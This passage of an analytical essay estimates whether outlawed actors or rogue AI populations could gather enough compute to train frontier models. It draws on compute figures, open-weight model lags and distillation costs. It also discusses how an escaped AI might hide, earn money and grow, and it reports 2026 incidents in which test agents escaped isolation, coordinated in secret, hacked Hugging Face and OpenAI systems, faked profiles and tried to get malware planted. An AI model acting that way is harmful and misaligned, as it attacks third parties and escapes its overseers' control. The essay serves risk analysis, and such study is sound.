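Distributing training helps most against the risk of losing everything in one raid. The nodes in a DiLoCo run all do the same job, so the others can continue when one is lost, as with the ten independent sites in the earlier example of splitting up a factory. Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or about one failure every half minute across the system. With the work divided among eight groups, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful training, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that could also drop failed chips. A group that recovered could copy the current weights from another and rejoin, an option Hezbollah did not have after it lost the missile plant at Masyaf.

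The experiments dealt with broken hardware, though, whereas in a police investigation one arrest can lead to the next site. Most of the runs also relied on a central component. Google's system sends every update through a central synchroniser, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged theirs through storage services run by Cloudflare, an American internet company that could close their accounts. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, although several developers wanted to build one.

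Training across many sites also removes the need for one enormous building and grid connection, which an outlawed group would struggle to arrange. But it uses more electricity in total because some of the computing is wasted, and somebody has to pay for that electricity at every site.

Distributed training makes the shortage of skill worse. Epoch AI considers it strictly harder than training in one place, because engineers face all the usual problems plus slow links, unreliable nodes and, in open runs, participants who cheat. Pluralis had to write much of its own software, even though it began with a free library called HiveMind. Still, much of the knowledge needed is public, and engineers can practise on small models first.

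Money and chips remain the firmest limits. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication methods change where the chips can be but do not reduce the number needed. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told the publication Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even with all their sites combined. Covenant-72B was trained on twenty nodes with a total of about 160 chips at any one time, equal to roughly 400 H100s. Judging by its batch sizes, the run took ten to twelve weeks. At that pace, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about two centuries.

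## How much computing power could an outlawed actor gather?

The 160 chips that trained Covenant-72B were a tiny share of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The stock had tripled in a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the total sold should reach 50 to 60 million by the end of 2026.

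The numbers in this table are rough but still useful for orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way.

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| World stock, sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| OpenAI's total use, end of 2025 | 1.7 million |
| Colossus 2, the largest single site, as projected for July 2026 | 1.1 million |
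| A Grok 4-sized run lasting three months | 180,000 |
| Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia | About 80,000 |
| Templar, the largest internet training network, at its listed speed | About 2,600 |
| The Covenant-72B run on that network | About 400 |

The Huawei figure assumes that Colossus 2 has reached its projected size, since Epoch AI gives Horinger as 7 percent of it.

Lawful companies own nearly all of the world's AI chips and use most of them. In December 2025 Epoch AI thought a significant fraction of the chips might sit idle for long periods, which would leave spare capacity for a loose network to borrow. By May 2026 it was describing a tight market in which chip rental prices had risen about 30 percent that year, so owners probably have less to spare than they did.

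### What volunteers and miners assembled

To estimate how large an internet training network could become, Epoch AI looks at two older networks. One is Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins for medical research. It peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second in the spring of 2020, when many people joined to help with coronavirus research. At that speed, it could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. That is similar in scale to the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's.

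Even this estimate is generous. Folding@home's computers worked on separate pieces of the problem and hardly had to communicate. With the sixfold penalty extrapolated earlier for training on 10,000 nodes, the same hundred days would provide about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of effective training compute. Many of the volunteers also left once the emergency had passed.

Bitcoin miners run machines that compete to solve arithmetic puzzles for new coins. Epoch AI values their equipment at about $30 billion, by multiplying the speed of the whole network by what one mining company reports paying per unit of speed. Mining chips can do only one kind of calculation and could not train an AI model, so the figure shows only how much scattered owners will spend on equipment if the network pays them. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, which could complete a training run of 3 × 10^27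 FLOP, six times the size of Grok 4's.

Both networks drew on people who owned their machines legally and could join openly. Miners order equipment from manufacturers, sign power contracts and sell their coins on open exchanges. Several mining companies are listed on stock markets. An outlawed actor could not advertise for contributors, and anyone who knowingly joined would risk prosecution.

China hosted more Bitcoin mining than any other country until its government banned it in mid-2021. The network's total computing power fell by about half within a couple of months, then recovered by around the end of the year. Miners had shipped machines abroad, mostly to the United States and Kazakhstan, and competitors there had expanded. Some mining also continued in China despite the ban. China could not shut down the network on its own because mining was still legal in other countries. An actor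 that every major government wanted to stop would have no comparable place to go.

Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that the largest training networks could grow between 30 and 3,000 times. That range depends on the starting speed. Epoch lists Templar, Covenant AI's network, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Folding@home's peak was less than three times that, far below the low end of the range. But Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP over about eleven weeks, which averages less than a tenth of the listed speed, and the range fits that lower starting point. The listed speed may be a peak or cover more than one run.

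### When the trends would meet

The largest public training runs over the internet are about a thousand times smaller than Grok 4's. Epoch AI calculates that they have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year. At these rates the gap shrinks fourfold each year, so it would close in about five years (ln 1,000 / ln 4). Counted from the end of 2025, that is the end of 2030. Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold.

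The date changes a lot if either growth rate changes. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the leading developers may be using so much of the world's chip stock that their computing power can grow only as fast as the stock, which grew about threefold in 2025. The last column shows that case.

| Yearly growth of internet runs | Year they catch up if the frontier grows 5-fold | Year they catch up if the frontier grows 3-fold |
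|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 2030 | 2029 |
| 15-fold | 2032 | 2030 |
| 10-fold | 2035 | 2031 |
| 7-fold | 2046 | 2034 |
| 5-fold | Never | 2039 |

Growth of 20-fold a year is easiest from a tiny base, and it may already have ended. The largest internet training runs that Epoch AI counted in 2025 used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so another year of 20-fold growth would take the record above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, a 2026 run, did not pass the 2025 record. A larger run may be under way, and one year is a short time to judge a trend. But even if internet runs grew 20-fold a year for two more years and then kept pace with the frontier, they would remain about 60 times smaller than frontier runs.

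Even the top row of the table is hard to believe. If the computing power used in frontier training runs grew fivefold a year for five more years, a run would take about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, some 500 times what Epoch AI thinks Bitcoin's $30 billion could buy. Finishing it in three months would take about 560 million H100-equivalents. If the world's stock of AI chips kept tripling every year until 2030, that would still be more than a tenth of the total, and the network would have to get the chips from owners with other uses for them.

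Epoch AI concludes that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade, but expects them to stay fairly close behind because chips and training methods keep improving. Its forecast covers lawful start-ups that recruit in public and pay their contributors, so it probably overestimates what an outlawed actor could gather.

### A population of rogue AIs

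The outlawed actor might also be a population of rogue AIs, copies of an AI system that run on machines nobody responsible controls and earn money to pay for more machines. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found no decisive barrier to such a population becoming large, but its researchers disagreed about whether one would ever pass 10,000 H100-equivalents. The chip stock then grew threefold in 2025, so a limit that seemed reasonable at the time of the analysis may now be too low.

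At the rental prices Denain and Wu use, 10,000 H100s would cost $130 million to $260 million a year. They would provide about 0.6 percent of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs 45,000 chip-years, so 10,000 chips in one place would take four and a half years to finish it. Spread over a hundred nodes, with the 2.5-fold slowdown extrapolated earlier, they would take about eleven years. In three months, the 10,000 chips could perform roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the Folding@home figure.

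If the estimate from METR's more cautious researchers were ten times too low, the population would have 100,000 H100s and could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in under six months at one site. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and the chips would cost more than a billion dollars a year.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes a scenario in which rogue AIs could be numerous and still unable to improve themselves much. They appear in mid-2026 after someone openly releases a capable model, and about 100,000 copies are running by November 2026 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. Most of them earn money. The early ones only have enough computing power to adjust their existing weights (fine-tuning) or improve the software around them. The scenario is a fictional story that includes forecasts, and its first dates were too early. In October 2026, *Clarifying types of rogue AI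 activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical.

Later in the same scenario, a far more capable system escapes from its developer and begins building its successor. If an AI could invent much more efficient training methods, counting its chips would underestimate what it could do. But its former developer would presumably still have the original system and could use the same methods on a hundred times as many chips.

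### Does hiding conflict with growing?

Turchin's *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* compares an escaped AI to "just another AI startup with additional burdens" and argues that its tasks conflict. It must hide from people and other AIs, improve itself to gain an advantage over its rivals, and accumulate money, allies and computing power. A large training run would make it easier to detect, but without one it would have no advantage. Gathering resources would also attract attention and take effort away from improvement. The AI could alternate between the three tasks, but that would take time, and its competitors would meanwhile be training on their own chips.

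*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, takes the opposite view. It warns that a system able to copy itself reliably could spread across the world's computers, hide, and resist shutdown "while continuously improving its capabilities". The survey does not explain where the computing power for that improvement would come from. But the improvement could consist of fine-tuning, which takes so little computing power that a small population of copies could do it. Turchin's argument applies to large training runs, where it seems mostly right.

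A reader of Turchin's essay objected that secret training runs are easy, since outsiders know nothing about the runs of start-ups such as SSI and Thinking Machines. Turchin agreed that this was a good point but replied that their data-centre providers presumably know who the customer is. An outlaw would have to hide its identity as well as its work, whereas these start-ups are open about their founders and investors.

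It is less clear how much of this anyone would notice. Epoch AI tracks 86 large sites that hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, so its tracking misses more than half. Governments have more sources, but nobody has tested how well they would spot an unauthorised run of moderate size.

Gathering resources conflicts less with self-improvement than Turchin suggests, because an AI needs resources to improve. It still has to choose whether each chip runs a copy that earns money or helps train a successor. Lawful developers face the same choice, but they can also spend investors' money. A rogue AI population would have only the money it earned or stole, so the more chips it moved to training, the less it could spend.

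The argument also depends on how fast other developers advance. If 10,000 chips take four and a half years to train a Grok 4-sized model, and the computing power used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, it will have grown about 1,400-fold by the time the run finishes. If other developers stopped or slowed, the hidden AI would fall behind more slowly, and a patient one might catch up. Proposals to slow frontier development, like the one Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei made in September 2026, would therefore weaken this obstacle somewhat. They would also give governments more time to find the AI, and the longer its training run lasted, the more chances investigators would have to detect it.

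Turchin thinks an escaped AI's strongest rival would be an AI that never escapes. It would help its owner pursue power while pretending to share the owner's goals, and it could use all of the company's chips. His scenario involves a pact with a billionaire and is quite speculative, but the point about chips does not depend on those details.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) repeatedly broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. In the largest known case, in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that they found a shared channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Tom's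 Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. The agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems and continued until 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity and the company began shutting the runs down.

The July agents, which newspapers called rogue, had hardly any computing power of their own. ITWeb compares them with a definition by researchers in Singapore and Berkeley, who call an agent self-sovereign if it earns revenue, controls its own funds, buys its own computing and copies itself to survive. The July agents earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing. They used machines that OpenAI had not given them, including Hugging Face's servers and a customer's workspace on another platform. Somebody else paid for all of these machines, and the agents lost access to Hugging Face's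 servers as soon as its staff shut them out.

The other incidents look similar:

- In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, disclosed that agents in its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles and attacked service providers. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* adds that the models tried to trick people into putting malware into an open-source project.
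- Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their incidents to test environments that were wrongly connected to the internet, according to Tom's Guide.
- In October a group of volunteer researchers found a fleet of agents on the cloud platform of Tencent, a Chinese internet company. The agents were trying to get past the protections of a map service to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. Tencent confirmed that they came from its tests of other companies' models, Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* reports.

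In all these cases the agents were running in tests, on computers the testers had provided. In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, a cyber security expert argues that an accident caused by inadequate containment does not show an AI choosing to escape. That is fair, but the expert also takes seriously the ability to link several weaknesses into a long attack, which an escaped AI would need. Sourbut sensibly distinguishes breaking into other people's systems and out of enclosures, which he says AI systems have already done, from full escape, which he says has not happened but may be near.

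ITWeb considers the remaining distance short because people can already buy the means for each of the four abilities in the definition. This may be true of a single agent paying for a few machines, but the argument is much weaker for a population of agents that has to raise well over $100 million a year, more than most armed groups take in.

Amodei's September essay makes a more alarming forecast. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes him as writing that within 6 to 12 months a stronger swarm could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", meaning a lasting network of hijacked computers. An AI would then hold computing power of its own, which none of the 2026 incidents came close to. Amodei was worried about the damage, which he put at hundreds of billions of dollars, and a network that did so much harm would quickly become the most hunted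 in the world. It would also be a poor place to train a frontier model, because most machines on the internet are phones, home computers and ordinary servers with slow connections. Folding@home needed an enormous number of volunteers to reach a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's training computing in a hundred days. A botnet could be larger, but it would constantly lose machines as their owners cleaned them.

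The July agents had access to far more computing power inside OpenAI than they found outside it. OpenAI has admitted that it could have responded earlier to warning signs in the weeks before the breach. An AI that misused its developer's chips to train a successor would not have to rent or steal any, but it would succeed only if the developer did not notice throughout the training run.

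## Does such an actor need to train a frontier model at all?

An outlawed actor that cannot gather the chips for a frontier training run can still download a model someone else trained. It would then have the capability without being able to build it, a distinction that helps explain the ceiling on non-state groups but does not reduce the harm the model can do. Several companies, most of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2026, the best of these have mostly trailed the best closed models by four to seven months.

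### A file instead of a factory

A group that stole fissile material would get a fixed amount, and one bomb would use it up. But an actor with a model's weights can copy them as often as it likes, and it needs no furnaces, spare parts or visiting engineers. Even if police seized its computers, it would still have the model as long as it kept a copy elsewhere.

Running a model also takes far less computing than training it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token it writes. At about two operations per parameter, that is about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. Training therefore took as much computing as writing about 54 trillion tokens, or about 360 million books.

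Training R1 in three months would take about 1,450 H100s at the 35 percent utilisation used earlier. One server with eight B200 chips can run the finished model, because its weights fill about 670 of the server's roughly 1,500 gigabytes of chip memory at 8 bits per parameter. But every running copy occupies chips, so a shortage of chips still limits how much work an actor can get from a model.

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove the safeguards, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

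### How far behind the free models are

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The table compares this with AISI's results and with others listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

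| Published | Measured by | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| Mid-2026 | AISI | Hacking, models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Mid-2026 | AISI | Hacking, models from 2026 | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Working out furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
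| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |

AISI's figure for 2026 comes mainly from GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested it on a simulated break-in to a company network, which has 32 steps and which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concludes that the gap has narrowed, but Epoch AI's October figure, from a newer model and different tests, does not obviously support this. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

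Developers' own figures tend to look better. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known software flaws. The independent estimates of six or seven months are probably more reliable, but free models have still become much more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

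All these lags are measured between release dates, which makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He thinks both very likely have far better models in-house than Z.ai does.

The supply of free models also depends on decisions that an outlawed actor cannot influence. According to Epoch AI's April newsletter, Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases, and Meta, once the best-known champion of open models, has wavered. If all the strong developers stopped publishing weights, outlawed actors would fall behind, much as Myanmar's resistance did when China restricted drone exports. But they could keep using every model they had already downloaded, because weights do not wear out. Someone could also steal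 a closed model's weights, which would remove the lag for that model.

### Improving a downloaded model

An actor can also train a downloaded model further. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's description of the new model, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from a large body of text. Z.ai reports that the new model did 50 percent better on the company's own coding test and more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai released the two models about two months apart and says hacking ability grew faster than it had expected.

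The cheapest way to add skill to a model is to train it on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's newsletter says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. One pass over that much text takes a model with 32 billion parameters about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. This would take about 600 hours on one H100 and cost $900 to $1,800 at the rental prices used earlier. Generating the answers and making several passes would cost more, but a small group could still afford it.

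A 32-billion-parameter model that learned from R1 in this way scored 62 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 72 percent for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34 percent, so a very small model lacks much of R1's ability.

Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a tenth of its rivals' computing power could use distillation to narrow the gap severalfold, but probably could not close it. Distilled models may also do well on the tests they were trained for but worse on everything else. Leading companies can also restrict their best models to selected customers.

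Lambert does not think distillation explains GLM-5.3. Z.ai used more varied practice tasks and more computing power, and its team has worked on this line of models longer than almost anyone in the industry. An outlawed group would struggle to assemble such a team, but it can download the finished model.

### Why training gets cheaper

An actor that did want to train its own model could wait for the price to fall. Training gets cheaper as chips do more computing per dollar and better algorithms need less computing. If the cost of reaching a given performance falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that costs *C* today will cost *C*/*g*^t after *t* years, so more actors can afford it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) calls this the access effect. In the same period, a developer with a fixed budget *B* becomes able to train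 a model that would cost *B* × *g*^t today, which the paper calls the performance effect.

Every developer gets both effects, so the biggest spenders still reach each new capability first, and smaller developers reach it some years later.

The delay depends heavily on *g*. The table uses a training run that costs $1 billion today, which is within the estimated range for renting enough chips to repeat Grok 4's training. I calculated the yearly rates from figures that Pilz and colleagues collected, all from 2023 or earlier.

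| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Years until the run costs $100 million | Years until it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | Cheaper chips only | 6.6 | 13 |
| 2.4-fold | Cheaper chips, plus better image-recognition algorithms, 2012–2019 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 3.2-fold | A company's claim to have matched GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, 2020–2022 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3.8-fold | Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy, 2017–2021 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

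The first row assumes that leading companies keep all their better algorithms secret. An outlawed actor with $10 million would then wait 13 years, compared with about four in the lower rows. At the end of that wait, a leader that had kept spending $1 billion would still have a hundred times as much effective computing. Leaders have also increased their spending, which widens the gap.

The model also assumes that actors use only the systems they train themselves, which is untrue when developers release open-weight systems. When a developer publishes its weights, everyone gets the capability at once, years before most could afford the training.

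Recent models suggest that the price can fall much faster than any rate in the table. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, scores 147. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's total. A run that size would need about 2,100 H100s for three months, and renting them would cost $7 million to $14 million.

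Comparing with Grok 4 overstates the fall in computing. Its compute figure is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the model was probably inefficient for its size. GPT-5, which scores 150, took perhaps eleven times as much computing as Kimi K2.5. Moonshot also had to pay for experiments before its final run, and Anthropic has accused it of training on Claude's answers.

Even with those reservations, matching Grok 4's abilities now takes much less computing than repeating its training run. A rogue population with 10,000 H100s at one site, the size METR's researchers disagreed about, could do a run like Kimi K2.5's in under three weeks. Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, used about a twelfth as much computing as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI points out that rules that depend on watching large data centres cannot cover models small enough to train over the internet. Such an actor would still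 be behind the frontier of late 2026, which has moved well past Grok 4.

### Can AI supply the missing scientists?

Aum failed to make effective biological weapons partly because its members lacked tacit knowledge. A chatbot can describe laboratory technique, but people still have to learn it through practice. AI development is different because nearly all the work happens on a computer, and an AI system can in principle do that work.

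A modest number of chips could run a very large staff of AI workers. An H100 running a model like R1 at a tenth of the chip's peak speed would write about 1,350 tokens a second. A thousand H100s could then run about 13,500 copies, each writing 100 tokens a second, if we ignore the computing needed to read text. By comparison, Aum's science ministry had about 300 people. AI workers also reduce the risk of informers, since a project that needs a dozen people is much more likely to stay secret than one that needs hundreds.

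Thousands of copies of a model are not much use if none can finish a difficult project. In AISI's simulated break-in, GLM-5.2 stalled partway, and AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Research also depends on carrying out long plans. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the gains from using AI in AI research at the leading companies as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years.

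Some people expect AI research to speed itself up. Suppose AI systems that do research double the efficiency of their own software, so that the same chips can do twice as much research. The next doubling will take less time than the last if it requires less than twice as much research, and more time if it requires more than twice as much. Nobody knows which is true, and the answer could change as the easier ideas run out.

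Research also needs experiments, which already use most of AI companies' computing power. These would compete for chips with the AI models doing the research. If experiments limit the pace of research, an outlawed actor with 10,000 chips would gain little from running more copies of a model.

Lawful companies can also use AI systems to do research, and they have far more chips. Epoch AI expects that automated research could widen the gap between developers with a lot of computing power and those with little, even if each developer's share of the chips stays the same. Automated research would therefore probably make an outlawed actor more capable than it is today but leave it further behind the leaders.

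### What an escaped system takes with it

A rogue AI would already be a trained model, so it would not need to download one. Xu and Shulman (2021) ask how much that is worth in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. They imagine that a company, Alpha, spends a trillion dollars training an AGI, Alice, which then copies itself onto the internet. Alpha initially has between a hundred and a million times more resources than Alice, so it seems that Alice could not compete.

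They compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. The employee has only 0.01 percent of the fund's money, but also knows its trading strategies, which another fund would pay for, so the employee's true share of the fund's resources might be closer to 10 percent. Similarly, Alice has its own weights, which Alpha's future revenue depends on heavily.

Xu and Shulman then estimate what a rival company would pay for the weights. They assume that a monopoly would be worth one to three times the cost of training, that competition would halve the profits, and that the rival would win 10 to 50 percent of the market. These assumptions put the weights' value at $50 billion to $750 billion, although Xu and Shulman give $1.5 trillion as the upper figure. They also quote Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who argues that if investors see powerful AI coming,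 they will pay for slightly weaker systems first, so training would return perhaps three times its cost rather than thirty.

A commenter on the essay objected that a second seller can cut profits by far more than half, because the two can undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of production. Xu replied that he was unsure, and that another copy of software costs very little to produce.

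If a free open-weight model matches Alice within four to seven months, a buyer of Alice's weights is paying only for a lead of that length. The buyer would also be getting stolen property from a seller who could sell the same file to everyone else. The weights would lose value very quickly unless Alice could keep improving, and a large improvement would again take a great deal of computing.

Xu and Shulman are still right that an escaped system starts with the product of an enormous investment by others. If it escaped from a leading company, it would also start at or near the frontier, unlike any downloaded model.

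### Catching up and doing harm

Other commenters thought that comparing resources was the wrong approach. Donald Hobson argued that a weaker party doesn't need to outgrow a richer one, because it can sabotage, steal from or deceive it. An outlawed actor could therefore do great harm without matching the frontier, just as a group with one nuclear warhead endangers a country with thousands. The evidence suggests that such an actor can't match the frontier, because the leaders have more chips and benefit from the same advances. But the level of ability needed to do great harm is fixed, and free models keep getting better.

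How an outlawed actor's model compares with the frontier does matter for some of the actor's aims. A rogue AI population that sold its work would compete with lawful companies selling similar or better work. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated break-in cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Customers who can legally buy work that cheaply will not pay an outlaw much for it. Interconnects similarly argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open models make the tasks they can already do very cheap.

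Hacking shows what AI at a fixed level of capability can do. Firefox's developers publish the code of security fixes before the updates reach users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Axios, citing researchers at the company Dream, reports that attackers had already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Neither case was a catastrophe, but both required skill that used to be scarce and expensive.

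Better-equipped defenders might still keep ahead. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models to detect and automatically respond to attacks by weaker ones. Even if progress stalled and others caught up in quality, the leaders could run many more copies. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

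Henry Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A few months of warning is useful only to organisations that can act within that time.

Pilz and colleagues accept that some technologies favour the attacker however good the defender's tools are. In their example, a model that predicts how proteins behave may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design. In such cases the leaders' advantage offers little protection, and the risk depends on whether anyone dangerous has reached the required level of capability.

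For software, the defenders' case seems reasonably strong in the long run, because a repaired flaw stays repaired for everyone who installs the update. It is weaker for the next few years, while many organisations are slow to update and each new open-weight model finds flaws that the last one missed. For biological weapons, an outlawed actor would still need a laboratory and people who can work in it. A model could reduce how much those people need to know beforehand, but it would not give them the site, the equipment or the practice that Aum lacked.
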